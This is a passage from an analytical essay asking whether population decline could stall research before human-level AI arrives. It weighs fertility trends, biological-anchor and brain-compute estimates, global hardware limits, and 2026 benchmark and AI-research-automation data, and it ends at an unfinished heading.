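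Hanson relies on the usual evolutionary argument, which is that the decline must end because groups that have many children, and whose children do the same, come to dominate the population. The Amish, a Christian farming community in North America, number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would reach 8 billion in a little under 300 years, which fits Hanson's expectation of a decline lasting several centuries.

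The extrapolation is not a realistic forecast, since the Amish would run out of cheap farmland long before then. It also depends on parents continuing to have many children, and most of those children staying in the group, for three centuries. If women have six children and 85 per cent stay, each woman adds about five members to the next generation. With three children per woman and two thirds staying, she adds only two, and the group slowly shrinks even though its families are large by modern standards.

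The evidence on whether parents pass high fertility on to their children is mixed. Studies of rich countries generally find that people from large families have somewhat more children than average, but the link is weak. Jason Collins and Lionel Page, in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019), added such a link to the UN's projection method. In their projections, fertility in rich countries tended to rise over time, and the population came out larger than the UN had forecast.

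Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues reply in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022) that inherited fertility does not guarantee a recovery in population. High-fertility parents may still have too few children who want large families themselves. Fertility is also falling within many high-fertility groups, and if it drops below replacement in all of them, the population will shrink however closely children follow their parents. This seems logically right, but a single group that kept having large families and retained its children as members would be enough to bring about a recovery.

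Hanson doubts that such a recovery would quickly restart innovation. The groups he has in mind, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, keep their birth rates high partly by staying apart from the surrounding culture. He writes on Overcoming Bias that they would lose little by resisting innovation in a world without much of it, and he expects them to discard many of the values and inventions that people now hold dear. He compares them to the early Christians, whose larger families helped them take over a declining Roman Empire. He also argues that innovation would restart only after the economy had regained its old size, or later still if the habit of innovating had died out.

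Population decline does less damage in the growth models, because even a small research workforce makes some progress. If the population falls by 1 per cent a year for 300 years and then grows by 1 per cent a year, with the same share of people in research as today, technology doubles after about 640 years. The decline delays the invention by about four centuries compared with a constant population, but does not prevent it.

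The weak point is the assumption about the share of people who work in research, because a farming sect whose children leave school at fourteen produces few researchers. But people who leave the sect, or their descendants, can become researchers. If a tenth of each generation leaves a growing group, the number of leavers grows as fast as the group, and some of their children and grandchildren will go to university. For research to remain stalled, the high-fertility groups would have to either keep growing, keep nearly all their children and continue to reject research, or take over the institutions where everyone else does research.

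## What brains, evolution and existing hardware say about the difficulty

Whether the remaining innovation is enough to reach human-level AI depends on how hard the problem is, which we can roughly gauge from biology. The human brain already does everything human-level AI is supposed to do, runs on about 20 watts, and was not designed by anyone. Researchers have used these facts to estimate how much computing it would take to run a human-level system and how much it would take to find a design for one. Running one seems to require little computing by today's standards, but finding the design could take more than the world will ever have.

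### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too. In the same way, birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers later made a similar argument.

The brain at least shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible in a small, low-power device. How hard it is to find a working design is a separate question. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two versions of the argument from biology that address it.

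One version of the argument from evolution is about how difficult the problem is. If evolution found a design for intelligence without foresight, such designs can't be extremely rare, and engineers, who can plan ahead, should find one too. This assumes that engineers search at least as well as evolution does, and that assumption needs separate support.

In the other, more literal version, programmers could repeat evolution's search on a computer. They would create many slightly different programs, keep those that do best on a test, vary them and test again. This would work even if nobody understood intelligence, but it needs an enormous amount of computing.

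Engineers would probably need less search than evolution did, because much of evolution's selection went into traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Larger brains also use more energy and take longer to mature, so greater intelligence often brought no net advantage. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste could cut the computing required by many factors of ten, but they can't say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25 such factors.

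### Why our own existence proves little

Human-level intelligence evolved on Earth, but we can't infer from this alone how hard it is to evolve. Whether it evolves on nearly every planet with life or on only one such planet in 10^1000, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did.

This selection effect undermines the inference that because evolution produced intelligence, building it can't be very hard. We can still conclude that intelligence is physically possible, because brains exist, however unlikely their evolution was.

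How much the selection effect weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about how people should reason from their own existence. Suppose ten people wake up in numbered rooms if a coin lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, and you find yourself in room 7. On the "self-sampling assumption", you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the people who exist. Your chance of being in room 7 is then one in ten after heads and one in a thousand after tails, so heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails. The "self-indication assumption" adds that your existence is itself evidence for tails, because tails creates more people who could be you. This cancels the evidence from the room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

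If the self-indication assumption is right, the evolutionary argument still holds. People like us would exist on 10^1000 times as many planets if intelligence evolved easily, so our existence is overwhelming evidence that it does. But Shulman and Bostrom note that this conclusion would follow even if all the biological evidence pointed strongly the other way. The assumption also implies that anyone who sees even the slightest chance that there are infinitely many observers like us should be certain that there are. An assumption that can override almost any observation is a poor basis for a forecast, so the argument is worth testing without it.

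### Evidence that survives the objection

The selection effect guarantees only that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, yet biologists also find a good deal of it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

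So once animals had simple nervous systems, some could become fairly clever without astronomical luck. Luck could still have played a part earlier. Nervous systems like ours may have evolved only once, and the common ancestor may have had some hidden feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins inherited from a common ancestor.

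There could also be a very difficult step between a crow's intelligence and a person's. A chess program plays superbly, but nobody can turn it into a scientist by making it bigger, and an octopus's brain might have similar limits. Only one living species has reached human level, but this is weak evidence of such a step, since the first species to get there may crowd out the others, and people have already driven many large animals to extinction.

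The timing of evolution is also evidence about the difficulty. Robin Hanson, in earlier work that Shulman and Bostrom draw on, imagines people who have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. The hardest lock might normally take a million years, but in the successful attempts it takes about as long as the other hard ones, because anyone who took longer failed. The time left at the end is also about as long as each hard lock took. So if a lot of time is left, there cannot have been many hard locks.

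The sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion years, so life here has used roughly 80 per cent of its available time. If intelligence required n extremely improbable steps in sequence, the share of planets with intelligent life where it evolved this early would be about 0.8^n. That is 21 per cent for seven steps, 1 per cent for twenty and about two in ten billion for a hundred. The evolution of intelligence therefore probably didn't depend on a long series of such steps. On the same model, at most one of them took place in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

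But the timing does not show how hard each step was. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is probably very rare on planets like ours, since it appeared so late in the Earth's habitable period. Even a single step might have had odds of one in 10^1000. If that step was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can skip it, because they start with electricity and silicon. It would matter only if it involved the design of brains, and even then engineers, unlike evolution, could study billions of finished brains.

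### How much computing a brain does

Engineers measure computing in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of expressing the brain's abilities in FLOP per second.

The method he trusts most starts from the brain's parts. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each carries between 0.1 and 2 signals a second. If a computer needs between one and a hundred operations to imitate each signal, imitating them all takes roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

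He also made an estimate by scaling up from parts of the visual system that computers can already imitate. He gives this estimate less weight because nobody knows exactly what those parts do or how typical they are of the rest of the brain.

Physics limits how much computation a brain can do. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature uses at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Because each operation would normally erase at least one bit, the brain probably performs no more than about 7 × 10^21 operations per second.

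Carlsmith concludes that it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10 per cent. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. The figures assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly and, most importantly, that somebody has written or trained the right software. His estimate covers only running a human-level system, and training usually takes more computation. One image-recognition program uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

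### How much computing it might take to find the right program

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computing it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a model that could transform the economy. She used six reference points, which she called anchors, because there is no single biological answer, according to a guide to her work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

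The lowest estimate is based on the computation a brain performs in a human lifetime. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because machines need far more experience than children do, then raised it again because companies had already tried the possibilities needing the least computation without success. Her median was about 10^28 FLOP.

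Three of the anchors are based on training a neural network somewhat larger than the brain in the usual way. The computation required then depends mainly on how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. If half a minute is typically enough, her median estimate is 10^31 FLOP. If it takes about a year, as it might when the skill is learning a new profession, the median is 10^38. Another anchor is based on the assumption that engineers could specify such a network as compactly as the human genome specifies a brain.

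The highest anchor is the computation needed to repeat evolution's search. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, most of them no more complex than tiny worms, and that each nervous system performed about 10^4 FLOP per second. That gives a total of 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons.

Shulman and Bostrom made a similar calculation in 2012, with a far wider range. They estimated that repeating evolution within a year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total, depending mostly on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. (The inputs they list give 10^34 at the lower end, not 10^31.) *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, starts from solar energy instead of a count of animals and converts it into computing at the efficiency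 of a human body or brain, which gives upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP. The paper is an unpolished draft, so its closeness to Cotra's figure is only modest support for that figure.

Cotra gave about a 90 per cent chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, and thought 75 per cent would also be defensible. One of her reasons is that engineers have already done far better than evolution on some tasks. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP, which she estimates all the world's animals perform in a hundredth of a second.

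Even so, 10^41 is not a firm upper limit, because it covers only what happened inside animals' heads. Programmers would also have to simulate the world around the animals. Shulman and Bostrom think that a simple artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, but nobody has shown this. If intelligence on Earth was a lucky accident, repeating evolution once would probably not produce it again.

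### How the 2020 estimates have aged

Cotra combined her anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms, and expected transformative AI around the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that she predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well but badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure has been about 3. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, an easier problem on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. When John Crox put recent data into a later version of her model, the model gave a date of 2030.

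A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist objected that the whole forecast assumed computing would keep getting cheaper, until people could afford even a very wasteful method. The retrospective replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that AI seems likely to arrive before chips stop improving. But if research stalls, chips would stop improving too, so the objection is more serious here than for a forecast of the next thirty years.

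The recent data correct estimates of how fast computing and algorithms improved, but they do not test the anchors themselves. Nobody will know which anchor was closest until somebody builds human-level AI. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method more modestly, as a way to set limits on when AI might arrive. Limits also matter more than a precise date for the plateau, because they can be compared with what the world's hardware could do.

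### What the world's chips could do

An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Cooling, networking and idle time bring that down to 10^12 or less. Newer chips are more efficient, especially when they calculate with less precise numbers, and 5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule is a generous estimate for the best hardware of 2026.

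Running such chips on 1,000 gigawatts would take more than a quarter of the electricity the world generates, or around twenty times what all data centres used in 2024. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, the chips would perform 10^24 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^31 a year, which is a tenth of Cotra's estimate for all the animals combined.

The table compares that supply with Cotra's six medians. The last column assumes that algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020, which makes them about 700 times as efficient by 2026.

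| Anchor | Median, 2020 algorithms | Time on 1,000 gigawatts | Time with 700 times better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 3 hours | 14 seconds |
| Neural network, short lessons | 10^31 | 4 months | 4 hours |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 95 years | 7 weeks |
| Neural network, medium lessons | 3 × 10^34 | 950 years | 1.3 years |
| Neural network, long lessons | 10^38 | 3 million years | 4,300 years |
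| Evolution | 10^41 | 3 billion years | 4 million years |

With the generous figure for 2026 chips, all these times would be a fifth as long. Repeating evolution with the 2020 algorithms would still take about 630 million years, roughly as long as animals with neurons have existed. The last column is least reliable for evolution, because researchers measured the efficiency gains on today's neural networks, not on simulated natural selection.

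Actual training runs are much smaller. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. The computation used in the largest runs has recently grown about 3.6-fold a year, so the largest run of 2026 may use around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, although companies seldom publish the number. Because algorithms have improved, matching that run with the methods of 2020 would take about 10^30 FLOP. That is well above the lifetime anchor and within a factor of ten of the short-lesson anchor, but a hundred-billionth of the figure for evolution's search.

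Running human-level systems is a completely different matter. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, 1,000 gigawatts of chips could run a billion of them, about a hundred times the number of human researchers in the world. The largest operational data centre, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, is xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. It could run nearly a million. (At about 10^21 FLOP per second, this one site matches the estimate for all the world's computers that Restrepo cites, so that estimate is already too low.)

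All this depends on Carlsmith's range. The next table is based on the assumptions that a chip with the speed of an H100 costs $30,000, lasts five years and uses a kilowatt, including cooling, and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| FLOP per second for each system | Power for each | Cost per hour | Number on Colossus 2 | Number on 1,000 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10 watts | 1 cent | 95 million | 100 billion |
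| 10^15 | 1 kilowatt | 80 cents | 950,000 | 1 billion |
| 10^17 | 100 kilowatts | $80 | 9,500 | 10 million |
| 10^21 | 1 gigawatt | $800,000 | none | 1,000 |

At the top of the range Carlsmith finds plausible, a system would cost about as much as a well-paid professional. At 10^21 FLOP/s, each system would need its own large power station, and human-level AI might not be worth using even if it could be built. He thinks it unlikely that a system would need more than that.

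So existing hardware may be enough to run human-level systems in large numbers, even though brute force would never find them. In that case, developers mostly lack knowledge of what to run, which has to come from research or from training methods that use far less computation than evolution did. If the research succeeded, companies could immediately run the result on chips they already owned.

### How much better chips could get

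The brain's efficiency is evidence that chips can become far more efficient. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, it achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, ten times the generous figure for 2026 hardware. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman treats this as a reasonable target for mature technology because biology has already reached it. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP per second, the target is a hundred times higher.

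Landauer's principle sets a more distant limit of about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per joule for an ordinary computer at room temperature, assuming each arithmetic operation erases about a thousand bits. That is about 300,000 times the 10^12 in the calculation above. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle exceed this limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

Even at that limit, repeating evolution on 1,000 gigawatts would take about 9,000 years. Finishing in one year would require about 9 × 10^15 watts, nearly a twentieth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Better chips alone therefore cannot make brute-force search practical, and finding human-level AI by search would require a much more efficient method.

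### If chip design stopped improving

In a stall, engineers would eventually stop finding better chip designs, but factories could keep making the old ones. Accumulating more chips would then be the only way to get more computing power, and chips, like other capital, wear out. If factories made 10 million H100s a year and each lasted five years, the stock would level off at 50 million, enough to run about 50 million systems that each need 10^15 FLOP per second.

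Running 1,000 gigawatts of chips would require a billion chips and replacing 200 million of them a year. At $30,000 each, the replacements would cost $6 trillion a year, about a twentieth of world output. A rich civilisation with a strong reason to pay could afford that, and mass production would probably lower the price.

Shulman calculates that capturing 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth would provide about a million watts per person. With today's chips, that could run around a thousand brain equivalents per person. Beyond that point, waste heat would begin to make the planet uninhabitable. Even with that much computing power, repeating evolution's search would take about 300,000 years.

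The rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much energy available as the Earth. If people captured a twentieth of it, even today's chips could repeat evolution's search in about an hour and a half. This is physically possible, but people would have to build an industry far larger than the Earth's without much new technology. A civilisation short of workers could hardly do that unless its machines could already build one another.

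Running chips for longer can partly make up for having fewer of them. With 2020 algorithms, a fixed stock drawing 1,000 gigawatts would reach the medium-lesson anchor after 950 years. But if the workforce shrank and the stock of chips fell with it by 1 per cent a year, all future computing would total only 100 years' worth at the starting rate, or about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. That would be just enough to reach the genome anchor, but not the medium-lesson one. Better algorithms would help such a society far more than keeping old chips running, since six more years of algorithmic progress at the recent rate would cut the 950 years of computing to little more than one.

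## Measurements of AI progress up to late 2026

Existing hardware may be enough to run a human-level system, but nobody yet knows what program to run. Measurements of AI systems give some idea of how fast developers are progressing toward one, and whether they have met an obstacle that more effort doesn't overcome.

### What a stall would look like

If AI research had met such a barrier, AI systems would have stopped improving even as developers added more inputs, such as computing power, money and researchers.

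Inputs have certainly risen. Training runs have kept getting larger, and so has the revenue that helps pay for them. At the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. It was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 when Todd calculated the total for *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Results can also flatten for reasons other than a barrier. Once every system gets nearly full marks on a test, further progress hardly affects the scores. A company may train a better model and not release it. Progress also slows when inputs stop growing, even if the next discovery is no harder to make than expected.

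### Time horizons

The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR pays specialists to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the system takes. The system is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

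*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every five months over this period, with no plateau.

The method becomes unreliable for the strongest systems. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the system usually fails, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the collection. METR's uncertainty range for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had also measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. If the curve levelled off there, the cause could be a shortage of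 hard tasks.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, so the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the later gains, which came at task lengths where difficulty rises steadily with human time.

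The curve could be the lower half of an S-shape, with a ceiling further up. METR finds no evidence that growth is slowing, but points out that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would give very different ceilings. The series is therefore evidence against a ceiling near the level of current systems, but does not rule out a higher one.

### The capabilities index and two hard tests

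Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale, so new tests can replace those the best systems have mastered. The leading score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

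Semi-endogenous growth theory would predict a steady rise in the index for a field whose inputs are growing fast. The rise rules out a stall up to September 2026, but we can't tell from it how much of the progress would continue if the inputs stopped growing.

Scores on individual tests have risen more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The best AI system scored 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that connects any model to the games. With software that included memory features designed by OpenAI, it scored 99.9 per cent. The foundation considers the lower figure the fair one for comparing models.

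FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had since corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but these changes cannot account for a gap that large.

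Both tests used problems chosen to be very hard for the AI of the day. If a general barrier lay just above the capabilities of 2025 systems, scores on at least one of these tests should have stayed near zero.

### Why full marks on a test don't cover all of research

Testers and the companies that train AI both need tasks with answers they can check, so tests and training favour the same kind of work. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many solutions and developers reward the ones that work. This is easy for code and mathematics but hard for choosing a research direction, because years may pass before anyone knows if the choice was right.

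METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself listed: a computer can score every task, none requires dealing with other agents, few involve a limited resource, and few can be ruined by a single mistake.

Reliability is another gap. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 per cent success is a low bar. A system that got each step right half the time would complete a ten-step project about once in a thousand attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts solve this problem when someone can recognise a correct result, so unreliability does most harm where results are hard to check.

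METR extended its tests in November 2026 to cover longer and more open-ended work. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI systems are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research and development, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports continued exponential gains on some tasks and weaker results on judgement. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

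In everyday work at AI companies, AI seems to handle much shorter tasks than test scores suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of internal tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from test scores imply lengths 33 to 41 times greater. Part of the difference arises because task length is measured by how long people take. METR's contractors are new to the task, whereas a company's own engineers know the code and may finish the same job up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference in speed would still leave a three- to fourfold gap.

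### How much of AI research AI now does

Most figures on AI progress come from companies reporting on themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. The agents still rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, as irtafax's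 *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a follow-up published in November, gives success rates for agents working alone:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In both months, success fell by about ten points when the task length doubled. If that pattern held for longer tasks, agents in October would have handled 8-to-16-hour tasks about as well as agents in March handled 2-to-4-hour tasks. That would be two doublings in seven months, close to the pace on METR's tests. Naam finds much slower growth between June and October at an 80 per cent success rate, so real-world progress may be slower where reliability matters. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports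 OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to delegate easier tasks, success would rise without any improvement in the agents.

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

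Outside tests of whole research projects are rarer, and agents do worse in them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, but they fit the other evidence that agents are better at carrying out research than at judging what makes it worth doing.

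METR has also compared the costs of AI and human research, using a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spend roughly $2,500 worth of time on each 1 per cent improvement, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, tried to improve an entry that people had already refined many times. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best two gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and people became the cheaper choice once the budget passed a threshold that varied by model but was at most $3,300. Newer models may do better.

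### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards is AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). It invited METR to examine the claim.

METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and reached a different view in November. It estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to passages quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D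 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling is therefore at best out of date.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. METR's best guess is 80 per cent, and it is confident that training computation did not start growing faster. But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also mentions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas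 and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Staff estimates are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up work. Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimate that it makes them around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats such polls as very weak evidence. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They thought the tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they were 19 per cent slower, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at estimating their own speed.

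OpenAI used a more careful question, asking researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, agents multiply the team's work by about 1.7. This estimate is still self-reported, but it is far below 12.

Even a real doubling would not mean that AI progress could sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) find that the strength of the feedback between AI and AI research depends on the product of the responses around the loop. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more research output makes AI 0.8 per cent better. The product is 0.4, so an initial gain of 1 per cent brings a further 0.4 per cent, then 0.16 per cent, and so on,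 for a total of about 1.67 per cent. If the product were one or more, the gains would continue without any outside push.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation on existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger. METR's later estimate is compatible with this. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. A loop with a product of 0.4 is enough to turn 1.2 into 2. Such a loop amplifies the growth of chips, staff and spending, but it would not sustain the same rate of progress without that growth.

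### If the inputs stopped growing

Spending cannot multiply every year for long. An industry that used 1 per cent of world output and tripled its spending annually would need all of world output in just over four years. Cheaper chips could keep computing power growing after that, but more slowly.

Suppose that time horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace, and that computing for AI research and training grows 3.6-fold a year, as fast as the largest training runs. Computing then doubles every six and a half months, and each doubling brings about 1.6 doublings of the horizon. Computing has grown so fast that all the computing used so far equals only about nine months of use at the current rate. If use stayed at that rate, the total would double in about nine months, but the next doubling would take 19 months and the one after that 37.

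The result depends on where past gains came from. Researchers would continue to find better methods even with a fixed supply of chips, and those methods accumulate. Gains from larger training runs would end as soon as the runs stopped growing. The table shows the horizon as a multiple of its starting value.

| Years from now | Computing keeps growing | Computing frozen, all gains from accumulated research | Computing frozen, half of past gains from larger runs |
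|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 64 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 33,000 | 26 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1 billion | 71 | 8.4 |

In both frozen columns, progress slows without reaching a ceiling, but the waits differ greatly. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours would take a little over two years on the current trend, about 15 years if all gains came from accumulated research, and about 300 years if half had come from larger runs. If computing also shrank by 1 per cent a year, as it might with a shrinking population, AI would still reach the one-year horizon if all gains came from accumulated research. It would never do so if half had come from larger runs, because that would take about 300 years' worth of today's computing and the shrinking supply would only ever add up to 100.

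The calculation includes computing as the only input and assumes that each doubling stays equally useful. It also leaves out the possibility that better AI will increasingly speed up research, which would shorten the wait. Even so, it shows that today's exponential curves are weak evidence about how AI would progress once research inputs stop growing. If AI progress slows around 2030 because spending has levelled off, the slowdown alone would not prove that there is a technical barrier.

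### The pauses of 2026

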